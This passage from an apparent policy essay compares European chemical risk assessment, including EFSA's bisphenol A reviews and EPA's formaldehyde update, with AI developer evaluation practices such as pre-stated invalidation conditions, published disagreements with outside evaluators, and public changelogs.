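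EFSA's screening criteria would be easy to adapt to AI models. Before new evidence arrived, a developer would identify the assessments with the largest data gaps and the models closest to a threshold. But many AI thresholds are written in words, so nobody can say exactly how close a model is, whereas a toxicologist can compare intake with a guidance value. A fixed list may also become an excuse to ignore evidence that doesn't fit it. The criteria are therefore more useful for deciding what to review first than what to ignore.

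EU agencies that disagree on a substantive scientific question have to publish their reasons, as EFSA did over bisphenol A with its German counterpart and the European Medicines Agency. AI evaluators could publish their disagreements with developers in the same way. A public disagreement is more informative than a single rating that hides it, even if the bisphenol A documents settled little and let each side cite the experts it preferred. Outside evaluators would need to see the same evidence as the developer and have the right to publish, but Anthropic kept a veto over METR's latest review.

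### What chemicals could take from AI evaluation

The Code of Practice requires developers to state in advance what would invalidate their conclusions. A chemical agency could do the same by promising to reopen an assessment if, for example, average intake doubled or a reliable study found harm below a certain dose. This would avoid later arguments about whether the evidence was strong enough.

However, EFSA could hardly have predicted in 2006 that a study of mouse immune cells would matter most. Manufacturers' lawyers might argue that any evidence not on the list was too weak to count, and companies could design their studies to avoid the listed conditions. The agency could reduce both risks by stating that the conditions are examples, as the Code does.

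When new intake data arrive between full assessments, an agency could also recalculate the margin and publish a short update instead of waiting years for a complete review. But chemical assessments can support binding rules, and companies and campaigners need a chance to comment before the basis of a rule changes. Short updates are therefore riskier for disputed changes of method than for new measurements. For example, a year after finishing its full evaluation of formaldehyde, EPA used a memorandum to propose a different assumption about cancer at low doses.

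Of these ideas, a changelog takes the least work. American agencies already keep public files on their decisions, but a reader may have to compare hundreds of pages to find out what changed. One objection is that opponents would search a changelog for grounds to sue. Another is that whoever writes it can play down a change, as Anthropic arguably did when it called its new weapons threshold a clarification. Playing down a change is harder when the changelog has to give numbers. For bisphenol A, EFSA could have shown in three lines how much each change in its calculation had lowered the guidance value since 2006.
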